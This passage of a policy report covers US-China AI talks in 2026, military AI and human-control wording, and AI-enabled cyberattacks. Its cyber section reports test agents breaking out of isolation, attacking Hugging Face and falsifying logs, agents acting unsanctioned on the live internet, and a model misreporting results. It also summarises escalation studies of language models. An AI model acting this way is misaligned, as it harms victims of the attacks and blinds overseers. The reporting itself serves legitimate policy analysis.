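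Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, spoke at the same dinner. He called for cooperation to remain the main theme of relations and offered to expand it in trade, technology and cultural exchange, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), which carries a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV. In that report, only Bessent gives specific plans for AI. In his speech, he also praised the two new boards and an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

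A week later, shortly before the leaders met, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' summit. The main result on AI was the Shenzhen understanding. Bessent told CNBC the next day that it was one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US government broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included it (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

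Chinese state media gave a vaguer account. In the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi repeated his general call for human control of AI in much the same terms as in Washington in September. This call does not show that he accepted a rule about military action.

Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. He said that he had spoken with Xi about AI and that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report that Mint cites. But at the APEC summit, VOA reported, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called it "almost completely good", while saying it had some bad elements and needed watching. He may accept rules that Washington makes itself or agrees with Beijing, and object to rules from international bodies. But he named no regulation that he and Xi both wanted. The Fox News remark suggests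 some movement from his September wish to leave SI where it was, but it created no new commitment.

### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held the session they had promised for November. The Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and that officials were preparing it through the trade consultations, meeting in person and online to settle the agenda, participants and topics. No readout, list of participants or outcome from such a session had come to light by early December 2026.

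The date may be wrong. The udn report names no official who confirmed it, and 27 November was the day after Thanksgiving, an awkward time for an American delegation. In the speech that the report cites as confirmation that preparations had begun, Bessent pointed to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the next step.

The lack of any announcement after 27 November also suggests that officials may not have met that day, because China's commerce ministry had publicised related meetings quickly. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports that the Board of Trade's working group on agriculture first met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that the ministry described the meeting publicly the next day. The ministry had also acknowledged the New York exchange on AI within days. This isn't proof, since either government might prefer to keep a technical discussion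 private.

The Shenzhen summit could have been the promised exchange. When the White House published its fact sheet in September, The Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the expected meeting between Trump and Xi. If that reading is correct, the two governments kept their written commitment on 19 November, when the presidents discussed AI. But five days after the summit, a Caixin caption still described the next dialogue as set for November, which suggests it had not yet happened. The caption isn't conclusive, because it may only repeat the September announcement.

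If the Shenzhen session did not count and no other took place, the two sides missed the only deadline that both had put in writing. A short delay would do little harm by itself, but the two sides never scheduled a second round of the Biden-era talks.

The next obvious opportunity is the December G20 summit of large economies at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, which both leaders said in September they intended to attend. But neither government's September summary links the summit to the AI dialogue, and no plan for an AI session there had become public by early December.

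### Who runs the talks, and who is missing

The AI dialogue takes place within the existing trade talks rather than a new organisation. In May 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to continue that year's tariff negotiations. Sixteen months later Bessent and He added AI to the same series of meetings, and China's commerce ministry said it would handle follow-up work under the trade mechanism as well. The commerce ministry therefore speaks for China about the dialogue, while the internet regulator oversees Chinese AI services.

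This arrangement has two advantages. The trade teams had met seven times before they first discussed AI, so the channel was already working. Bessent also travelled with Trump to Shenzhen and could raise issues with the president directly.

The Treasury also helps to make AI policy. It is helping to write the classified benchmark for frontier models under the June executive order. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on Chinese access to AI chips, although the Commerce Department normally writes such rules. In Geneva, Washington refused to discuss export controls. He Lifeng now deals with the head of a department that helps to write them, which makes it more tempting to bring them into a discussion about safety.

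The trade teams are much less suited to the three concerns that analysts identified before the May summit. Negotiating limits on autonomous weapons would require the two defence ministries, but the Treasury secretary announced the Shenzhen understanding, and the militaries are working on their crisis memorandum separately. Detailed talks on cyberattacks would need the agencies that defend networks, and probably the intelligence services that break into them. Talks on biological weapons would need health officials and laboratory security specialists. Any serious comparison of frontier models would also need the people who test them.

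Some of these people may already be involved. Public accounts of the New York exchange name its two leaders but not the rest of the delegations, so Bessent and He could have brought specialists with them. The governments have not announced any regular role in the talks for those specialists. Bessent and He have the authority to agree to an incident channel, but they will have to rely on other agencies to decide which model failures are serious enough to report.

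Trade disputes are another risk to the AI dialogue. Ámbito reported that in late November Trump was threatening tariffs of up to 20% on China and other economies, which Beijing dismissed as a "political manoeuvre". The agricultural working group still met that week, so the threat did not stop the trade talks. But if either side suspended those talks altogether, the AI dialogue would lose its chairs and its meeting schedule.

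### What is written, spoken and undefined

| Subject | In writing from both governments | Only spoken or reported | Undefined as of early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | Bessent expects the two sides to compare ways of testing models | Agenda, participants and frequency |
| November session | An exchange by or in November | A date of 27 November, from udn | Whether it took place, or whether Shenzhen counted |
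| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one | Bessent wants alerts about serious incidents | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel and what follows an alert |
| Non-state actors | Nothing | Bessent's "protocol" of May | Its form, and which models it would cover |
| Military action | Nothing on AI | The Shenzhen understanding, from Bessent | What "major" means, and whether Beijing accepts the same wording |
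| Regulation | Nothing | Trump's remark that both leaders want it | Which rules, and who would make them |

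## What could they agree on autonomous weapons and military AI?

The most realistic next step is a written promise that AI will never have authority to launch nuclear weapons. Both governments accepted the principle in 2024, and neither has announced a weapon that the promise would rule out. Limits on conventional weapons that choose their own targets are much less likely, because both militaries want more of these weapons and neither could easily check what the other was doing.

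### Weapons, advice and nuclear command

People use "military AI" to mean at least three things: weapons that choose targets, software that advises commanders, and AI in nuclear command.

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone that a pilot steers by radio isn't autonomous, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI. Ships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980.

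Advisory software sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans, and people then decide. The Israeli army reportedly used two such systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to list suspected militants and places to strike in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing these systems with weapons that decide and attack by themselves.

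Nuclear command includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the advice given to a leader, and the systems that carry the leader's order to the forces. A government could use AI for warning and advice without giving it any power to launch.

The main danger of autonomous weapons is their speed. If an American drone near Taiwan mistook a Chinese coastguard ship for a warship and fired, Chinese drones might fire back within seconds, before an officer on either side knew what had happened. If a human crew made the same mistake, there would be more time for someone to stop the exchange.

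The danger of advisory software is that people stop questioning it. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had very little time to check, fired and killed both airmen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations in the same way unless governments define which decisions people must make. But he said there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

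A misread sensor matters most in nuclear command, because a leader who believes missiles are on the way may have only minutes to respond. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that American missiles had been launched, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An AI system that presented such warnings as if they were almost certain would make that judgment harder.

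Automation can also prevent errors. Some targeting experts hope software will check proposed targets against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. This is one reason a ban on all military AI has little support, even among people who worry about the technology.

### What language models do in simulated crises

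*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) tested the danger of escalation by having language models play governments. Eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers repeated the exercise with five models and three starting situations. All five models escalated in some runs, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

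A later experiment produced far more nuclear use. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In about 95% of them, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model surrendered, though all-out nuclear war was rare.

Neither study shows how people would have behaved in the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the researchers then asked the models to simulate those teams. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly.

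The 95% figure comes from 21 games in which no lives were at stake, nuclear weapons were among the available moves, and the models had full control, which no government proposes to give them. It is not an estimate of how often AI would start a nuclear war. Companies have also replaced these models with newer ones that may behave differently. The experiments are still a good reason to keep language models away from launch decisions and to distrust their advice in a crisis. They are much less relevant to drones, whose targeting software mostly recognises objects rather than reasoning about strategy.

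### The statements of 2024 and 2026

The table compares Biden and Xi's Lima statement on nuclear weapons with the Shenzhen understanding. It relies on Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* for the Lima statement and on The Straits Times' report of Bessent's interview for the Shenzhen understanding.

| | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
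| Main wording | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" |
| Who confirmed it | The White House in a statement; an official Chinese summary made the same point | Bessent, in a television interview |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Major military actions of any kind |
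| What it leaves open | AI in warning systems and in advice to leaders | What is "major", and what a person must do |

The 2024 statement is narrow, but both governments endorse it and its meaning is fairly clear. In Lima the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague to hold either government to.

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more, but Bessent described it in three ways that differ in scope. He referred to "major military actions" and, much more broadly, to "any military decisions". He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which covers only the start of an operation. Under that last wording, a commander could order an attack and leave every later choice to machines.

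Beijing has not confirmed any of these versions. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* summarises the Chinese account, in which Xi only repeated his general call for human control of AI.

The two governments did put other security promises in writing that day. After Trump and Xi met, Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them, and the three issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published similar versions. None of the declaration's reported points concerns AI. Perhaps officials had not settled the wording on AI in time, or perhaps Beijing did not want it published.

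### What do "major" and "involved" mean?

The two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough (TechRadar, *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*). Three examples show why these decisions matter.

Suppose an officer sends 200 drones to destroy air-defence radars along a stretch of coast, and the drones' software picks each target. The attack satisfies Bessent's sentence about operations, because the officer was involved in launching it. But if each choice of target is a "military decision", a person would have to approve every target. That could be impossible, because the enemy would probably jam the drones' radio links.

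Suppose a warship is under attack from missiles that will arrive in less than a minute. Its captain has switched the defences to automatic and can switch them off again. Few officers would accept a rule requiring approval for each shot, and most people wouldn't call one interception a major military action. But if the system shot down an airliner or a crewed fighter by mistake, it might start a war, so it is sometimes clear only afterwards whether an action was major.

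In the third case, software plans a large strike. It proposes 300 targets, matches weapons to them and sets the timing, and a general approves the plan after reading a summary for five minutes. The strike meets both conditions because it is a major action and a human is involved. But the general may have checked almost nothing, and the person aboard the warship may have exercised more real control by deciding when and where to turn the defences on.

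A requirement that people be "involved" does not specify which decisions they must make, so a useful definition of involvement would name them. For a swarm, it could require a person to set the area, the duration and the types of target, and to be able to call the swarm back where a radio link exists. For a planned strike, it could require someone to review each target near civilians or nuclear forces.

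### What do American rules require?

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons whose current version dates from 2023. It allows autonomous weapons but requires reviews to ensure that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in WTOP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases are exempt from a special review by senior officials, because such systems may have to react faster than a person can.

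Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in June 2026. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which passed in early September, and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum calls for AI that commanders can control, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person could meet that standard by watching a weapon and intervening if it went wrong, without approving the attack beforehand.

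American targeting doctrine is moving the same way. The Pentagon approved a revision in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. The revision says that people now initiate actions, but foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter containing these passages is about the future, so it does not authorise the use of such systems now. It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

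The doctrine and the Shenzhen understanding are compatible only if monitoring counts as involvement. If Washington uses that reading, it will have to accept it from Beijing too.

The Trump administration has also resisted limits from a supplier. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed to use it for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful. He then tried to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

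The planned Autonomous Warfare Command shows how much Washington expects to depend on uncrewed weapons. Hegseth justified the command partly by the spread of cheap precision strikes, and drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, seeking to triple such spending, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

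The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gives officials until 7 January to send Trump a nominee for commander and until 1 October 2027 to have the command partly working. Vincent writes that Congress has to authorise the command, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law, though the unusual budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. The memo similarly says that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

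Many of the command's drones could still have human pilots, so creating the command would not break the Shenzhen understanding. But the memo came 11 days after the Trump-Xi meeting, and none of the main milestones Vincent lists concerns human control.

### What does China want to ban?

China can call for a ban on autonomous weapons while continuing to develop most of them, because it defines the weapons it considers unacceptable very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of such a weapon:

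- It is lethal.
- It operates without any human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what people expected.

A ban that covers only weapons with all five features would cover almost no weapon that a military would want. The 200 drones in the example above would be acceptable if their operator could recall them or if they attacked only radars. Commanders have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that might attack their own troops. China therefore gives up very little by supporting a ban on these terms.

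The Chinese military wants AI for many of the same reasons as the US military. In his report to the Communist Party's 2022 congress, Xi called for faster development of uncrewed and "intelligent" combat forces. Chinese military writers expect AI to shape planning and command as well as individual weapons. Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

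China has published no detailed equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders know less about who must review a Chinese weapon before troops use it. This secrecy leaves China open to the charge in Trump's June memorandum that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Trump uses that charge partly to justify faster American adoption. China could answer it by publishing its review rules, and would give up little by doing so because the rules need not include any technical secrets.

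### How have they acted at the UN?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

A group of government experts made some progress in September 2026, when it agreed on a report containing "elements for an instrument", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Campaigners then wanted the convention's review conference, held every five years, to order a year of negotiations on a binding treaty.

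The conference began on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and ended early on 21 November. The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said that governments had missed an opportunity.

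The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules. More than 100 countries favoured a treaty. China's part in the final bargaining is less clear.

The American position has hardened in votes at the UN General Assembly. The United States supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, then voted against another in 2025. China abstained both times. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons.

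In the same week, Washington announced an understanding with China about human involvement and declined in Geneva to support binding rules on nearly the same subject. The Trump administration may prefer promises that it can interpret itself. China has been more willing to discuss a binding ban, but under the narrow definition above. A treaty would require the two countries to agree on both the definition and whether the rules should be legally binding, whereas a political declaration could avoid the second question.

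### Why is human control hard to verify?

Governments can use satellite images to count missile silos, but not to check whether a person approved a drone's target. The same drone may attack with human approval on one flight and without it on the next, after someone changes a software setting. Inspectors who examined the drone would learn only that both modes were possible.

Evidence from an actual attack isn't much better, because public information often does not establish how much a human was involved, as Anews notes. A military could record every human approval, but it could also forge the records. To prove they were real, it might have to open its software and communications to the country most interested in jamming them.

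Even an accurate record would show only that someone pressed a button. Prompt Media describes the risk that operators approve a computer's recommendations automatically. To judge whether an operator exercised real control, inspectors would have to know how long the operator had to decide, what the screen showed, and how often operators rejected the software's advice. Militaries could share some of this information from training exercises without revealing wartime plans, though a rival would suspect them of choosing flattering examples.

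These problems also affect a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, since neither country could inspect the other's launch systems. But that promise needs much less verification than one about conventional weapons, because a leader has a strong reason not to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever the rival does. With conventional weapons, a country might win a battle by secretly removing human control.

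### What could they put in writing?

A nuclear agreement could start from the 2024 wording and say that no AI system may order or carry out a nuclear launch. This would be more specific than "human control", which a government could claim to have kept even if a person only switched the system on. It would still allow AI to be used for warning and advice, where over-reliance is the greater danger. The two countries could reduce that danger by also requiring people to check any warning of an attack against a separate source before acting on it.

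They could negotiate this in the dialogue on nuclear risks promised by the three-way declaration from Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, in The Korea Times, notes that the declaration sets no timetable and that China has always rejected three-way talks on reducing arsenals. A rule about AI would not limit the number of Chinese warheads, so Beijing would have less reason to refuse. Including Russia would make the commitment more valuable but could delay it, so Washington and Beijing could sign first.

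Matching declarations on conventional weapons would be weaker but still worth having. Each government would publish the same few sentences about human involvement, with examples of what they cover. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that Trump refused to negotiate limits on AI development, but that need not prevent the declarations, which would restrict only how militaries use AI. Their main benefit would be that either side could cite the text when it complained. If Beijing would not publish even Bessent's sentence about major operations, Washington would learn that the two presidents had understood each other less well than Bessent suggested.

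In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Dozens of countries endorsed it, but China did not, which should lower expectations for the talks. China may be more willing to accept a text it helped write.

Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft would probably do the most to prevent an accident. The United States and China already have rules for unexpected encounters between crewed ships and aircraft, including a 2014 naval code under which crews should communicate by radio and avoid threatening manoeuvres. Because a drone may have nobody to answer the radio, new rules could set minimum distances, require a recognisable signal, and give each side a way to reach the other's operators. They could also cover what happens to a drone that breaks down or that the other side picks up. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American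 underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China took several days to return it.

Each side could check compliance with these rules by watching how the other's craft behaved, without seeing their software. For example, it could observe whether a drone kept its distance, whoever was controlling it. Territorial disputes in the South China Sea would complicate the negotiations, since Beijing objects to some American patrols however safely they operate. The two defence ministries would also have to write the rules, which would be easier alongside the planned memorandum on military crisis communications than in a dialogue run by Bessent and He.

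## What could they agree on AI-enabled cyberattacks?

The United States and China could probably agree to tell each other when an AI agent breaks into the other country's systems without orders. They could also help each other against criminal hackers, although some Chinese hackers appear to work for the state as well as for themselves. A ban on espionage is unlikely, because both governments rely on spying and could secretly break a ban.

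Bessent has kept to the easier subjects. After the September summit, he said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. His reported remarks don't mention attacks by the two governments.

### Three attacks that look alike

Suppose an AI system breaks into a hospital network in Wuhan and the patient records go offline. An American intelligence agency might have ordered the attack, a criminal gang might be about to demand a ransom, or an agent that an American company was testing might have escaped its test environment. The outage would look the same to the hospital's staff in each case, and Beijing might have to respond before it knew the cause.

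If Washington ordered a cyberattack on China, only a US promise of restraint could have prevented it. If the attacker was a criminal gang, Chinese police would need evidence from whichever country its members or servers were in to catch it. If the attacker was an AI agent acting without authorization, Beijing would want the company responsible for it to stop it and Washington to explain convincingly what went wrong.

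### How well can AI attack a network?

The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated company networks, gives a model a goal inside them and records how far the model gets without human help. The attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first completion of all 32 steps by a model, in April 2026.

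The table adds results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and the December figures from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Published in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
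| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy (better-defended company) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no route deliberately left open. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, an amount a small criminal gang could easily afford.

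But the gang would not get the same model, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), there were also other limits: no security team was watching the network, one important protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models more access than AISI intended. The test therefore provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. AISI also thinks the test may have understated what the models can do, since a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

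Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He expects open-weight models to match them during 2027.

Negotiators would struggle to keep up with advances in AI's cyber capabilities. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat that trend. An agreement that listed forbidden AI capabilities could be out of date before anyone signed it, so it would be better to describe the harm both sides want to prevent.

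The Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has also reported significant progress with its own AI system for finding software flaws, according to RUSI, a London defence think tank.

### Hackers who use AI on purpose

In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into only a small number of them. Anthropic, which had detected the campaign in September, estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

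Claude also sometimes reported obtaining logins that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. These mistakes were a weakness of 2025 models and may not hold attackers back for long. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month Anthropic found the campaign, could reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By May 2026, the newer version of Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

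Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, and China denied involvement. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details others needed to check its conclusion. Anthropic had records of what the hackers asked Claude to do, which is unusually good evidence, but outsiders had to take its word for what they showed.

Criminals can get the same tools. Google said it had stopped a planned mass attack after criminals used an AI model to help find an unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI tools will let more states and non-state actors break into networks. Criminal use of AI is the part of the problem that most resembles the shared threat Bessent described in May.

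### Agents that attacked without orders

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

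Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington could have denied any American role in good faith and then had to withdraw the denial a few days later. Beijing might not have believed the second statement.

Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data from Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack, but China would have had more reason to suspect one after a similar breach.

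Like OpenAI, AISI has lost control of agents. On 28 July, agents in 10 of 122 runs of one test acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) points to further incidents at Anthropic and, according to a press report, Meta. AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in fully simulated exercises, again without its safeguards. The Next Web reports that the model carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a reason to expect more accidents, though not a forecast of how often agents will misbehave in ordinary use.

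All the companies in these cases are American. That may be because Chinese AI agents are safer, but it is at least as likely that Chinese companies disclose less. If both countries promised to report such incidents to each other, Washington might at first send most of the reports, and Congress would soon ask what the United States was getting in return.

### What caused the American outages of November 2026?

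No public evidence links the outages to hackers or to AI agents. The outages had several separate causes. AI contributed indirectly to some of them, because it had helped researchers find software flaws and organisations then broke their own systems while hurrying to fix those flaws.

The most serious failure stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that a contractor's technician was installing a router on a line with a hidden fault. He forced the change through and set off a flood of signals that shut down the network. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed its failure partly on a defect in a network fix, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal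 update.

A network that the NSA uses for classified messages also went down, on 17 November. The agency called it routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after repairs to PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP the month before. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) says banks reportedly gave a similar explanation. This explanation does not account for the grounded flights.

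Clayton told Congress on 18 November that the failures were "separate service outages" (Gooding, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information connecting them to one another or to a malign actor. Even some of Trump's allies accused the administration of hiding the truth (Los Angeles Times, *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans*, 2026). On 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the White House replaced its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. The outages led to the change, according to an NPR report (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

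The head of the aviation agency gave Congress the details of the ground stop 18 days after it happened, even though he was investigating his own network and had the contractor's cooperation. If a similar run of failures came during a crisis over Taiwan, the White House would face pressure to blame Beijing within hours.

### What became of the 2015 agreement?

In the closest thing to a precedent, Barack Obama and Xi agreed on 25 September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, and set up regular meetings of senior officials and a hotline.

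The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. A few months earlier, the US government had discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen its personnel records on more than 21 million people. The agreement would not have forbidden this, because the theft served intelligence work rather than a company. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, even expressed grudging admiration for the theft.

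Chinese theft from companies did fall, but the agreement was only part of the reason. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye studied 262 break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of links to China. It found that the number of break-ins had been falling since mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the military and to American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. The company could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the decline may be due to hackers becoming harder to catch.

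The theft never stopped entirely. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers targeted an American company the day after the agreement. FireEye saw 13 groups still active between September 2015 and June 2016. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The Justice Department charged two more alleged Chinese state hackers the next month.

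In 2015 the White House was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, which gave Xi a reason to settle before his visit. After the US imposed tariffs on China in 2018, the threat of further economic punishment had less force. Much of the hacking had also moved from the army to China's Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were more careful. The senior officials' meetings on cybercrime lapsed after 2017, so the two governments had no regular forum for raising complaints.

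The wording was also open to dispute. Stolen designs for a jet engine can help both an airline supplier and an air force, and an outsider can't easily prove which one the thief meant to help. An agreement on AI would have the same problem if it depended on intent.

### Accusations in both directions

Since 2023 Washington has been more worried about sabotage than about stolen designs. In February 2024 American agencies said a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. They concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a conflict. Another group, Salt Typhoon, broke into at least nine American telecom companies and obtained call records and some officials' conversations. In December 2024 the Treasury, which Bessent now runs, said Chinese state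 hackers had broken into its computers.

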